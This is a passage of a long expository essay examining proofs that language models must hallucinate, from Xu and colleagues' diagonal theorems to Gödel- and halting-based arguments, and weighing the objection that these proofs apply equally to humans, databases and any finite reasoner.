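# The objection that hallucination impossibility theorems apply to any finite reasoner

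## What the impossibility theorems prove

Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. They answer most questions fluently, but some of their answers contain falsehoods, such as an invented court case, a wrong date or a book that doesn't exist. These errors are usually called hallucinations. Engineers have made them rarer with better training data, search tools and checks on the output, but nobody has eliminated them.

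Since 2024, several groups have offered proofs that nobody will ever build a language model free of hallucinations. The proofs draw on mathematical logic and on the theory of computation, which studies what programs can and cannot calculate. Their main tools are Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, Alan Turing's halting problem and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Other researchers now cite the results as settled background. For example, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) lists two of the proofs under the heading "The Theoretical Ceiling". Critics reply that the same proofs cover anything that answers questions with finite resources, including people, databases and search engines, so we learn nothing specific about language models from them. The strength of this triviality objection depends on exactly what the theorems state, including the order of "for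 every" and "there is".

### The definitions

Much of the debate uses definitions from *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), which starts from the idea of a computable function. A function assigns exactly one output to each input. It is computable if some program halts on every input, after finitely many steps, with the right output. Some functions are not computable, such as the one in the halting problem, described below.

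Xu and colleagues then ignore architecture, size and everything else specific to language models. They treat a model as a computable function from strings of text to strings of text, with a training procedure that is also computable. They put all possible questions in one infinite list, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Training gives the model these questions in order, each with its correct answer, for as long as the trainer likes. The model after n examples is called hₙ, so h₀ is the untrained model.

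A ground-truth function f gives the one correct answer f(s) to each question s. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage n of training, its answer hₙ(s) differs from f(s) for at least one question s. A model therefore hallucinates if it gets just one question wrong at each stage, even a different one each time, but not if it makes a million mistakes early on and none from some later stage onwards.

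The definition also counts any output other than f(s) as an error, even a good paraphrase, and even "I don't know" unless f(s) is exactly those words. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, accepts the theorems as formally valid but objects that an honest "I don't know" is not a false statement. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli write in their discussion that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, which is not quite consistent with their formal definition, since it makes no exception for declining to answer.

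The theorems' central result is that for any fixed training procedure, there is some f for which the model makes at least one error at every stage of training.

### The diagonal argument on a small table

The first three rows of the table give the answers of three systems, g₀, g₁ and g₂, to three questions with whole-number answers.

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₀ | **4** | 7 | 7 |
| g₁ | 4 | **2** | 9 |
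| g₂ | 5 | 2 | **9** |
| f | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Adding one to each number on the diagonal (4, 2, 9) gives the bottom row, a set of true answers that none of the three systems matches. g₀ is wrong about s₀ because it answers 4 and the truth is 5. Likewise, g₁ is wrong about s₁ and g₂ about s₂. The same method works with an endless list of systems and an endless list of questions, where it gives a function f that differs from every system on the list on at least one question.

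The construction guarantees only that each system fails on its own diagonal entry. For example, g₂ answers s₀ correctly. The prover doesn't need to know what the questions are about, and picks the numbers in the bottom row after seeing the systems' answers.

### Theorems 1 to 3

Theorem 1 states that for any computably enumerable set of models, meaning a possibly infinite set whose members a program can list one by one, there is a computable ground truth f on which every model in the set hallucinates at every stage of its training. All current language models run in polynomial time (their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length), and such models fit inside a computably enumerable set, so there is a single f on which they all hallucinate.

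Each row of the table is now a model at one stage of training, so each model takes up infinitely many rows. To put all the rows in a single list, Xu and colleagues use Cantor's pairing function, which places model i, after j training examples, in row k = (i+j)(i+j+1)/2 + j. They then define f(s_k) as any string other than the answer that the model in row k gives to s_k.

This looks circular. A model that has seen j examples has learned from f's own answers, so its output depends on f, and f in turn depends on its output. The formula removes the circle, because k is never smaller than j. The system in row k has seen only f(s₀) up to f(s_{j−1}), and all of those come earlier on the list than f(s_k). So the prover can define f one question at a time:

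1. Row 0 is the first model, untrained. Ask it s₀ and let f(s₀) be something else.
2. Row 1 is the second model, untrained. Ask it s₁ and let f(s₁) be something else.
3. Row 2 is the first model after one example. Train it on s₀ with the answer f(s₀), which step 1 fixed, then ask it s₂ and let f(s₂) be something else.

Training a model and running it are both computable, so the procedure for constructing the ground truth f is a program and f is computable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which restates the theorem, adds that the proof presumes a ground truth definable outside the list of models. The diagonal construction guarantees that f is outside the list, because f disagrees with every model on it.

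Xu and colleagues write out the stages in full for a more concrete case in their Theorem 4, where the truth is an ordering of strings, like a ranking of films. At stage n, they train the model on every comparison among the first 2n strings, ask it whether string 2n+1 comes before string 2n, and put the two strings in the opposite order to its answer. The model is therefore wrong about the next pair however long training continues.

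Theorem 2 strengthens the result from one error per model to infinitely many. For every computably enumerable set of models, there is a computable f on which every stage of every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. The recipe needs only a small change, which is that f(s_k) must differ from every answer that rows 0 to k give to s_k, not only the answer on the diagonal. In the small table, taking the largest of those answers and adding one gives 5, 8 and 10 as the new truth, so g₀ is now wrong about all three questions. In the endless table, row k is wrong about s_k and every question after it, so it can be right about at most the first k questions. The theorem therefore gets its infinitely many errors from an f chosen to make each stage of a model wrong about all but finitely many questions.

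Theorem 3 extends the result to any computable model, polynomial-time or not. A program can list the set containing only a single model h, so Theorems 1 and 2 apply to that set. For every computable h, there is a computable f on which h hallucinates, and one on which it does so infinitely often. According to a footnote, f differs for different h.

The theorems move from one f for a whole set of models to a new f for each model because no program can list all the functions that halt on every input. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the short proof. If a program could produce such a list, f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, then the function g(x) = f_x(x) + 1 would be computable too, yet it would differ from every function on the list. More directly, some program calculates any given computable truth, and a model that runs that program makes no mistakes, so no single computable truth can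 make every computable model err.

According to Theorem 3, for every system there is a ground truth on which it errs. The prover constructs that ground truth specifically to make the system err.

### What is left when the system does not learn

Most of the proof above is there to handle training. For one fixed, untrained system h, it is enough to let the true answer f(s) to each question s be any answer other than h(s). Then h answers every question wrongly. This argument needs one question, two possible answers and a system that gives a settled answer, but it does not need h to be computable. Computability matters here only because it makes f computable too, which lets Xu and colleagues describe the truth on which h fails as one that some program could calculate.

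Letting questions have many right answers does not help either. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) proves a version for models that spread probability over several answers. The proof finds the model's most probable answer to a given question and declares everything except that answer correct. (If the model's favourite reply were "I don't know", that would be the one reply to count as wrong.)

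For a single system that does learn, f(sₙ) can be defined as anything other than hₙ(sₙ), so that the system always fails on the question after the last one it studied. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar diagonal argument against Rudolf Carnap's program of inductive logic, which Putnam took to be a search for a universal method of learning from experience. In Sterkenburg's streamlined version, a computable predictor watches a sequence of zeros and ones and assigns a probability to each possible next digit. The next digit is always one to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never settles on the right predictions. Xu and colleagues present their theorems as applications of existing learning theory and call Theorem 3 similar to work that Mark Gold published in 1967.

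### Reversing the order

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues also prove a positive result, Theorem E3. For any computably enumerable set of candidate truths, each a function that halts on every input, there is a model h that reaches a stage with no errors after finitely many training examples, whichever function in the set is the true one.

A method that goes back to Gold shows why. The model has a list of the candidates. After n examples, it finds the earliest of the first n candidates that agrees with all n examples, and answers every question as that candidate would. (If none agrees, it gives some default answer.) Suppose f is fortieth on the list. Each of the 39 candidates ahead of it either equals f everywhere, which does no harm, or differs from f on some question and is ruled out once that question appears among the examples. After finitely many examples, the model's answers match f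 everywhere. No observer can be sure that this has happened, because the next example might always rule out the current candidate, but the definition requires only that the error-free stage exist.

Theorem E3 covers every function that a program can calculate in polynomial time, because these functions belong to a computably enumerable set. One learner can therefore eventually learn them all.

The only real difference between Theorem 1 and Theorem E3 is the order in which models and truths are chosen. In Theorem 1, someone lists the models, and then the prover picks a truth on which every listed model fails. In Theorem E3, someone lists the truths, and then the prover picks a model that succeeds on all of them. The two theorems are compatible. Theorem 3 still applies to the successful learner, so there is a truth on which it fails, but that truth lies outside the set the learner was designed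 for.

### One truth for every system

A fixed-truth result instead shows that there is a single ground truth on which every computable system errs. That ground truth cannot be computable, because every computable truth has a program that calculates it.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves, as Theorem 8, that every computable model is wrong infinitely often on a single assignment of acceptable answers to questions, with at least one acceptable answer to each. The proof is the same as for Theorem 2, but with a longer list. Every program is a finite text, so one can put all programs in order. Removing those that fail to halt on some input leaves a list of every computable model. The only acceptable answer to the i-th question is then defined as the first string that differs from the answers models 1 to i give to it.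 "I don't know" counts as a hallucination, except on a question where it is that string.

Suzuki and colleagues call this technically stronger than Theorems 2 and 3, because the truth no longer depends on the model. They are right, but their truth is not computable, whereas Xu and colleagues' truths are. It is built from the list of all computable models, which exists as a mathematical object but which no program can produce, because no program can do the striking out. Suzuki and colleagues think little follows for practice anyway, and most of their paper argues that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small.

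The correct answers in these theorems are the same for all models, but the prover still chose them by looking up each model's answers and avoiding them. The halting problem also has fixed correct answers, but they aren't chosen this way. Its questions all have the form "does this program, started on this input, ever stop?", and each answer depends only on the program and its input. Turing showed in the 1930s that no program answers them all correctly. Suppose H is a program that always gives a verdict. We can write another program, D, that takes a program's text, uses H to predict whether that program stops when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. D loops forever if the verdict is "stops" and stops if the verdict is "loops". When D is run on its own text, it stops exactly when H's verdict is that it doesn't, so H is wrong about D.

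This proof also involves tailoring, but only the question is tailored, because the prover designs D with H in mind. The facts about which programs stop don't depend on H, so H and any rival are judged by the same standard.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, states a general principle about any set of numbers A whose membership no program can decide. A computable system that must reply Yes or No to every question of the form "is x in A?" is wrong somewhere, since otherwise it would be a program that decides A. It must be wrong infinitely often, because a programmer could correct any finite number of mistakes with a lookup table. Imamura treats this as a trivial consequence of classical work by Turing and Alonzo Church, and separates it from the claim that Xu and colleagues make about computable truths. "I don't know" does not count as a hallucination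 under Imamura's definition. A system that may abstain can therefore avoid every error by abstaining on everything, and the remaining problem is to determine how many questions it can safely answer.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns proof in formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of inference that a program can check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states that any consistent formal system in which one can do a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some statements in its own language neither provable nor disprovable. Imamura takes the further step to question-answering. For any formal system of this kind, no computable system answers Yes to every sentence that the formal system proves and No to every sentence that it refutes, even if the computable system may abstain on all the rest.

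### From undecidability to error at every stage

In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) use Gödel and Turing to argue for a stronger conclusion. They claim that every stage of a language model's work (compiling the training data, retrieving facts, interpreting the user's intent and generating text) has a non-zero probability of producing a hallucination, whatever engineers do. Most of their argument shows that some problem associated with a stage is undecidable, meaning that no program answers every instance of it correctly. This does not imply that the stage has a non-zero probability of error.

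The argument by Banerjee and colleagues that uses Gödel is about training data. Suppose that a model outputs the sentence "there are true facts outside my training data". If the sentence is false, the model has output a falsehood. If it is true, it is itself a fact outside the training data, so nothing in the data can verify it, and Banerjee and colleagues count an unverifiable output as a hallucination. The model therefore hallucinates either way. But the argument does not apply to a model that never outputs the sentence. A true output would not be an error under Xu and colleagues' definition if it were the right answer to the question. The data might also be able to verify the sentence, since a database that contains "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" verifies "Socrates is mortal" without containing it.

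(The definition moves again later on. When Banerjee and colleagues turn to fact-checking, a hallucination is any output that differs by even one character from that of an ideal model.)

For retrieval, Banerjee and colleagues reduce a known undecidable problem, whether a given machine accepts a given input, to the problem of whether a machine accepts only the one correct string. The printed reduction has a slip, since a machine may accept that input and others too, but it is easy to repair. The repaired version proves that no single program can tell, for every possible machine, whether that machine retrieves the right item and nothing else. It does not follow that any particular machine retrieves the wrong item. Similarly, no single program can tell, for every possible program, whether it adds whole numbers correctly, yet some programs add correctly. The paper's argument about the user's intent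 has the same problem.

The argument about generation relies on the halting problem. Some language models can simulate any program, so no general method can predict whether a model will stop. From this, Banerjee and colleagues infer that the model cannot know what it will generate, then that it can generate anything at all, and so that it can generate hallucinations. The weak step is from "nobody can predict it" to "it can be anything". For example, a program could simulate another machine and print the word "wait" after each step until that machine stops. No general method can tell us how many times the program will print the word, but it will never print a different one. In practice, as Xu and colleagues mention in an appendix, generation stops after a fixed number of steps if the model has not produced its stopping signal by then. A model with such a limit always halts, so anyone can find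 out what it will output by running it.

The theorems of Gödel and Turing contain no probabilities, so a non-zero probability of error has to come from somewhere else. One obvious source is softmax, the formula that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities. Softmax never gives a word a probability of exactly zero, and models usually choose each next word at random using these probabilities, so almost any text has some small chance of appearing. That chance disappears if the model always takes the word with the highest score.

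*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination research, cites Gödel and the halting problem to argue that some propositions will always be undecidable, whatever the architecture or data, and concludes that these inevitably lead to hallucinations. But an undecidable proposition leads to a false answer only if the model has to give a definite one.

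## The objection: the same proofs cover every reasoner

Very little in these proofs concerns language. The diagonal argument needs a system that answers questions, and the halting problem needs a system whose answers a program could calculate, but neither needs the system to predict words or contain a neural network. The triviality objection starts from this fact:

1. The proofs assume only that a system gives a settled answer to each question and, for some results, that a program could calculate those answers.
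2. People, databases and search engines also answer questions in this way.
3. So the theorems are true of people, databases and search engines too.
4. A failing that language models share with every other finite reasoner cannot be what is wrong with language models in particular.
5. So we learn nothing specific about language models from the theorems.

Anyone can check step 1 by reading the proofs. Step 2 is harder to settle, because a database can return nothing, and nobody knows whether a program could compute everything a person would say. Step 4 depends on what someone hoped to learn from the theorems.

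Some people who rely on impossibility theorems accept much of this objection. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* concludes that hallucination is inevitable for "any learning system operating over open-ended domains". Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, concedes that humans share the limit but argues that it still matters.

### The substitution test

A reader can find out what a proof depends on by replacing "language model" throughout with "human", "database" or "search engine" and checking whether each step still holds. If a step fails, it relies on something that language models have and the replacement lacks.

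Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues relies on three facts. The model gives one answer to each question, a program can work out the model's state after any number of training examples, and for any answer there is a different string that the prover can declare correct. All three facts hold for a program that ignores its training and replies "Paris" to every question, so Theorem 3 applies to it too. The prover only has to declare some other answer correct.

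Suzuki and colleagues use definitions that need even less adaptation to cover other reasoners. They define a language model as any deterministic computable function from strings to strings, and they drop the word "large" because size plays no part in their proofs. By this definition, a spell-checker or payroll system that halts on every input is a language model. Their proof that every language model hallucinates on infinitely many questions therefore applies to every program that always halts.

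Xu and colleagues deliberately define their class of models broadly. They allow the models unlimited training examples and time, and describe them as "far more powerful and flexible" than real ones. They reason that if even these models must hallucinate, so must the weaker models that companies build. This argument works only because the class is wide enough to contain every real model, and a class that wide also contains ordinary software such as payroll systems.

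Proofs based on the halting problem need an extra assumption to cover humans. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* proves that any standard language model is wrong about infinitely many questions of the form "does this program halt?". If it were wrong about only finitely many, a second program could run the model, correct its wrong answers with a lookup table, and so solve the halting problem. The proof relies only on the fact that another program can run the model, so it applies equally to any other program. It applies to a person only if some program could calculate that person's answers.

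### Three claims that often travel together

People who call the theorems trivial may mean that the theorems are not specific to language models, that they leave out how often and why models err, or that they restate old mathematics. Each of these claims can be true without the others.

A result can cover every reasoner and still be informative about errors. For example, no person, database or language model can correctly predict more than half the tosses of a fair coin on average. The expected error rate is exactly half, because earlier tosses carry no information about the next one. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* proves something similar about "arbitrary" facts, whose truth nobody could determine from the training data. A model must hallucinate facts of this kind if it is calibrated, which means roughly that the probabilities it assigns match the statistics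 of its training data. Kalai and Vempala write that the cause has nothing to do with the transformer, the neural network design that most current language models use. Even so, their result gives a minimum rate of hallucination, which Theorems 1 to 3 do not.

A result can also apply to only one kind of system without establishing how often that system errs. Suppose a model can read only the last 8,000 words of a text, and somebody asks it for the first word. Two texts of 8,001 words that differ only in their first word look identical to the model, so it gives the same answer to both and is wrong about at least one. A search engine that indexes the whole text doesn't have this problem. But the proof doesn't establish how often people send the model long texts and ask about the beginning.

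The age of the mathematics is a separate matter. Turing's theorem was new in the 1930s, although it applied to every program and gave no estimate of how many programs run forever. Old mathematics can be useful too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an OpenAI paper from 2025, argues that ordinary training produces errors even when the training data contain none. *Two mathematical perspectives on AI hallucinations*, a LessWrong post, explains the method. The proof turns a text generator into a classifier, which labels a sentence valid or erroneous according to the probability the generator gives it. The generator's error rate then has a lower bound that depends on how often this classifier is wrong. The post calls this a fairly simple application of well-understood learning theory, but also calls it illuminating.

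### Who makes which claim

Imamura makes all three claims, though not as complaints. Imamura says that the system in the proofs may be "neural, symbolic, statistical, rule-based, or hybrid" and that the results do not estimate hallucination rates. Imamura also traces the forced-answer case, in which a system must reply Yes or No, to classical theorems, and does not claim a new computability theorem even for the trade-off between abstention and coverage.

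The conclusion that the mathematics is old does not automatically extend to Theorems 1 to 3, whose truths are computable. The argument that these theorems also restate old results relies on Xu and colleagues' own citations of Gold's 1967 paper and a 1972 paper by Bārzdiņš and Freivald on predicting computable functions. Their new contributions are mainly the definition of hallucination, the application to language models and some experiments.

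Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* (2024) reports that Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks the proof by Xu and colleagues appears to be accurate but is too broad to give much insight into why specific confabulations happen. He added that the problem is more widespread than the proof shows, because models hallucinate even on simple requests. He also told the magazine that nobody can guarantee the factuality of what language models generate, so his criticism of the proof is not a defence of them.

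*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports how several models answered when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, and other models gave answers as large as 7. A few lines of code can count letters correctly, so no theorem about what programs cannot compute explains this mistake. A diagonal argument doesn't explain it either, since nobody chose the spelling of "DEEPSEEK" to contradict the models.

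Other researchers in the same article suggest causes that could explain particular errors. Dilek Hakkani-Tür of the University of Illinois says developers build models to always produce an answer, even on topics missing from the training data. Amr Awadallah, who runs the AI company Vectara, says models train on far more data than they can store, so they fill in the blanks. Engineers can test these explanations by changing the training or the amount of storage, but they can't test an explanation that applies to every possible program this way.

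Suzuki and colleagues go further than Kambhampati and claim that the diagonal results cannot, even in principle, explain practical failures. Their main point is that a model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still almost never give a wrong answer. Suppose users ask question s₀ half the time, s₁ a quarter of the time, s₂ an eighth of the time and so on. A model that is right about the first twenty questions and wrong about every later one makes infinitely many errors, but gives a wrong answer to only about one query in a million. The errors in the proof of Theorem 2 follow the same pattern, with each row wrong from some question onwards.

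Suzuki and colleagues conclude that people should blame poor data or poor algorithms when hallucination is a practical problem. Their positive result assumes enough training data of good enough quality, and some prior knowledge of how long users' questions tend to be. The example of the twenty questions shows that infinitely many errors need not mean frequent errors, but it doesn't show that errors are rare in practice, or that anyone could collect enough data to make them rare.

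### Bowen Xu's criticisms

Bowen Xu (not Ziwei Xu, the first author of *Hallucination is Inevitable*) objects less to the proofs than to the world they describe. Xu argues that some worlds make any answer wrong, and that errors in such worlds are not hallucinations in any useful sense. In Xu's example, a tester asks a model what 1+1 is, and when the model answers 2, the tester insists that the answer is 3. After retraining, the model answers 3, and the tester changes the answer to 4. The model eventually replies "I don't know", and the tester rejects that too.

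The illustration is slightly unfair to Xu and colleagues. Their ground truth f gives each question one permanent answer, so a model that memorises its training examples never gets a question wrong after seeing its answer, and the prover has to keep moving to new questions. But the illustration is right about the main point. The prover chooses the truth after looking at the model's answer, so no question-answering system could always be right.

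Another criticism is that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so there are only finitely many, and with enough data and resources a model could in theory have every question in its training set. This is a strong objection to the theorems about learning. If there are only N questions, a model that memorises its examples makes no errors after N examples, so it does not hallucinate by Xu and colleagues' own definition. But the objection does not help a model whose training has already stopped, because the prover needs only one question outside its training set to make it wrong. It doesn't help much in practice either, since 26 letters and a space can form about 10¹⁴³ different strings of 100 characters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

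Bowen Xu also rejects the assumption that each question has exactly one correct answer, since people can express the same meaning in many ways and "I don't know" is not simply a wrong answer. The diagonal proof also works when questions have many right answers, so paraphrases are easy to accommodate. Abstention is harder to accommodate because a model that is allowed to answer "I don't know" every time need never be wrong.

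Bowen Xu discusses *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* and the work of Banerjee and colleagues, and writes that humans cannot solve the problems in these papers either, because some have no logical solution and others take too much computation or too many resources. A language model could avoid hallucinating by replying that it is unable to solve the problem. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* almost concedes this when it describes a model that faces the halting problem as "forced to guess or refuse", since only the guess can be a false answer.

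Bowen Xu still believes that hallucination is inevitable, but for a separate reason: no learner, human or artificial, can be sure that the future will resemble its past experience. The post *Two mathematical perspectives on AI hallucinations* suggests more tentatively that, if no physical process can calculate anything that a computer cannot, many questions that divide people, such as complex moral dilemmas, may be formally undecidable, "so that we can only hallucinate answers". This is speculation, and people, like AI models, can decline to answer.

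### Arguments that prove too much

The objection has the same form as a much older reply. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God must exist, because a being greater than any other we can conceive would be less great if it did not exist. The monk Gaunilo answered that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. We know there is no such island, so something must be wrong with the reasoning, even if we cannot immediately find the mistake.

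Gaunilo's reply works because the conclusion about the island is false. Such a reply is much weaker when the parallel conclusion is true. For example, "everyone dies" is true of smokers and non-smokers alike. That doesn't make it false of smokers, but it can't explain why they die younger.

Theorem 3 also applies to a pocket calculator. It correctly implies that there is some ground truth on which the calculator errs, such as one on which 2+2 is 5. If the theorem applies to humans too, that is no reason to doubt it, but it is a reason not to cite it to explain why a chatbot invents court cases and a careful lawyer doesn't.

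The same substitution is a stronger objection to some of the conclusions people draw from the theorem. Xu and colleagues told Scientific American that for any language model there is "a part of the real world that it cannot learn". They reason that their formal world is part of the real one. By that reasoning, the calculator would also have to make real mistakes, because it gives the wrong answer in a formal world where 2+2 is 5. But that world is not part of the real one. The conclusion needs an extra premise connecting the tailored truth with questions people might actually ask.

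Xu and colleagues make an assumption of this kind, that people use language models as general problem solvers, and it leads to a better argument. Let h be any program that always gives an answer, and suppose that people can ask it what other programs print. As in the halting problem, write a program D that takes a program's text, gets h's prediction of what that program will print when run on its own text, and prints something different. Then h is wrong about D run on its own text. This time D always halts, because h always answers, so the correct answer is an ordinary fact about a program that anyone can check by running D. The argument counts "I don't know" as a failure, and it applies to every program offered as a general problem solver, so it still doesn't single out language models.

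Substitution can also refute an argument outright. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the sentence "there are true facts outside my training data" is a hallucination whether it is true or false. By the same reasoning, an encyclopedia would contain a hallucination if its preface included the sentence "there are true facts outside this encyclopedia". But that sentence is obviously true, and the editors made no mistake in printing it. As with Gaunilo's island, the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain an error. The error is to treat every statement that a source cannot verify as a hallucination.

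The reply "it applies to humans too" has been used as a refutation before. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) summarise an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that Gödel's theorem reveals a difference between minds and machines, because humans can see the truth of statements that a formal system cannot prove. A core objection, which Panigrahy and Sharan trace back to Turing, is that humans cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound. This is a serious problem for Lucas and Penrose because they conclude that humans are different. Theorem 3 makes no comparison with humans, so a similar reply does not refute it.

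Xu and colleagues do make one recommendation that depends on comparing models with people. They write that nobody can use language models automatically in safety-critical decisions without external aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases and human control, and they call this a direct corollary of their results. If the theorem also covers the human supervisor, it cannot be the reason to trust the supervisor more than the model. Their stated reason is that external aids supply information beyond the model's training examples, which supports using a good database as much as a person. They add that such decisions usually require empathy and ethical judgement, but no diagonal argument supports this claim about people.

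## The defence: a limit shared by all is still a limit

Xu and colleagues ask whether a fixed training procedure can produce a model that eventually makes no errors, whatever the ground truth, and they answer no. Their proof covers all programs, so it answers the question for language models too. The triviality objection assumes that people turn to the theorems to learn what is peculiar to language models, which is a different question.

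Similarly, no lossless compression program can shrink every file. There are 1,024 different files of ten bits and only 1,023 shorter ones (counting the empty file), so a program that shrank every ten-bit file would turn at least two of them into the same shorter file, and nobody could recover both. This argument applies to every compression program and doesn't show how any of them works, but it is enough to refute a company's claim that its program shrinks every file.

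This reply matters only if somebody promises a reasoner that never errs. Nobody promises that of human experts, so a proof that they err would refute nobody, but people do hope for it from language models. Xu and colleagues call it natural to think that hallucination will disappear as models grow, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes a "prevailing belief" that scale can turn every failure into an engineering problem.

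The theorems refute some promises about accuracy but not others. Theorem 3 rules out a model that would be right whatever the truth were. The argument about the program D, which prints something other than what a given model predicts it will print, rules out a model that always answers and is right about every question people could ask. Neither result refutes a company's promise that its chatbot will make no mistakes about the company's price list, because a lookup table could meet that standard.

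### Bigger models and second models

If only transformers had to hallucinate, engineers could look for another kind of network. But the theorems of Xu and colleagues cover every computable function, and anything engineers build by combining computable functions is also computable. The same breadth that makes the theorems look trivial means engineers can't escape them with a new design.

Xu and colleagues consider the usual remedies for hallucination. Adding layers to a polynomial-time model makes it larger, but it still runs in polynomial time, so it may capture more truths but never all of them. More training data rules out wrong candidates, but doesn't help if the model cannot represent the right one. Combining the answers of several models amounts to using one larger model.

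Prompting can help a lot on particular tasks, because it can steer a model towards a method that takes fewer steps. For example, a program that computes the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it, needs exponentially many steps if it recalculates all the earlier numbers every time, but only one addition per number if it remembers them. But Xu and colleagues also derive a corollary that no model can prevent itself from hallucinating. A model that caught and corrected all its own errors would be a computable model without errors, which Theorem 3 rules out.

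*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* takes the broadest view, stating that its results hold for any architecture, training procedure or prompt. It also states that a second language model cannot remove all of the first one's errors, because the diagonal argument applies to the second model too. Its printed proof that every model errs infinitely often has a slip. To return to each model repeatedly, the proof matches question k with model k mod (k+1), the remainder when k is divided by k+1. That remainder is always k, so the proof contradicts each model only once. Matching the questions in turn with models 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on repairs it.

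The conclusion about second models is correct, but it does not make a second model useless as a checker. Suppose model A gets a question wrong and model B corrects it. The pair is right about that question, and the theorem guarantees only that there is some other ground truth on which the pair errs. Engineers could repeat this until no user ever noticed a mistake, and the theorem would still hold.

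A checker can also reject an answer without supplying a better one. This helps if only false statements count as hallucinations, but not under Xu and colleagues' formal definition.

### Buono's reply

In an appendix to *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, Buono answers the triviality objection, stated there as "Humans Are Also Finite, So They Have the Same Limit". Buono calls it correct "in its essential spirit", agrees that the limit is universal, and denies ever claiming that language models are uniquely limited. Buono gives several reasons why the theorem still matters for them. It applies to actual models, it doesn't depend on their architecture or training, and people who use models in security-critical work need to know about it. Another reason is that joining a model to a verifier "restructures and relocates the incompleteness but does not eliminate it".

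The claim about verifiers depends on how Buono's theorem works. The theorem concerns finite syntactic systems, which consist of finitely many symbols, starting expressions and rewriting rules. If such a system is consistent and can encode statements about itself, it can neither derive nor refute some true statement about its own limits. Buono represents a language model as such a system, with one rule for each possible text up to the model's maximum length. Each rule adds the most probable next piece of text.

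This makes the model a gigantic lookup table. Buono concedes that practical models probably aren't expressive enough for the theorem to apply. Models constructed this way certainly aren't, because the table holds finitely many texts, while the arithmetic that the theorem requires has infinitely many numbers.

Buono therefore adds a verifier, such as the kernel of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The pair can be expressive enough even if the model alone is not, so there is some statement that the pair can neither prove nor disprove. A better verifier would settle that statement but would have another of its own. This argument is correct for the same reason Gödel's theorem is. But the verifier supplies all the expressive power. If a mathematician or a program typing at random replaced the model, some statements would still be neither provable nor disprovable, for the same reason.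 The proof doesn't depend on the language model, which is the point of the triviality objection.

Adding the verifier also changes the kind of failure. A model on its own can present an invalid proof as valid. Lean's kernel, if it has no bugs, rejects every invalid proof, and the remaining limit is that some true statements never get a proof. That limit produces no false answers, so the verifier solves most of the hallucination problem in formal mathematics.

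Buono warns that an attacker could exploit these gaps to make a system fail or produce incorrect results. The theorem guarantees only that there is a statement the system cannot settle. Whether this is dangerous depends on what the system does when it has no proof. A system that approves only proved code stays safe, though it will sometimes reject good code.

### Safety, regulation and human experts

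Besides their rule against automatic use in safety-critical decisions, Xu and colleagues write that people should always scrutinise models' answers about mathematics and logic. They call research and regulation on the safety boundaries of models "crucial and urgent", and want rules to stop people using models outside those boundaries. As evidence of harm, they cite an airline that was liable for its chatbot's bad advice to a passenger, and they warn that hallucinating robots could be dangerous.

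Some of this does follow from a premise that is equally true of human experts. We have licences, checklists, second opinions and audits because surgeons, pilots and accountants all make mistakes. Checking the work when an error could kill someone is good advice about anyone fallible. But people knew that surgeons were fallible without a theorem, and anyone who has used a chatbot for a while knows that chatbots are too.

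The theorems cannot justify stricter rules for models than for people, or more trust in a human supervisor than in a model. Other grounds might, for example if models' errors are harder to predict, or if nobody can hold models responsible.

Regulators don't wait for perfection before they relax a rule, so the theorems don't show that checks will always be needed, even though no future model will be perfect. If a model misread one X-ray in 10,000 and radiologists misread one in 100, a hospital would have good reason to prefer the model. The theorems are a stronger argument against a badly written rule. A law or contract that required a general-purpose assistant to answer every question and never hallucinate would demand the impossible, and lawyers could know this before anyone tested a model.

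The airline case is a poor example of the theorems because an airline's policies fill a finite document, and a simple program could look up the right passage. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities.

In an appendix, they also defend language models, writing that using one is a trade-off between precision and efficiency. Occasional errors are therefore acceptable when speed and volume matter most, they argue, while people can and must verify the output when precision is critical. They expect engineers to make hallucinations less severe, and they value unexpected outputs that could inspire artists, writers and designers. These claims are compatible with the theorems, which give no error rates, but don't follow from them. For example, human verification is worthwhile only if the human is likely to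 catch the model's mistakes, which is an empirical question.

### The experiments

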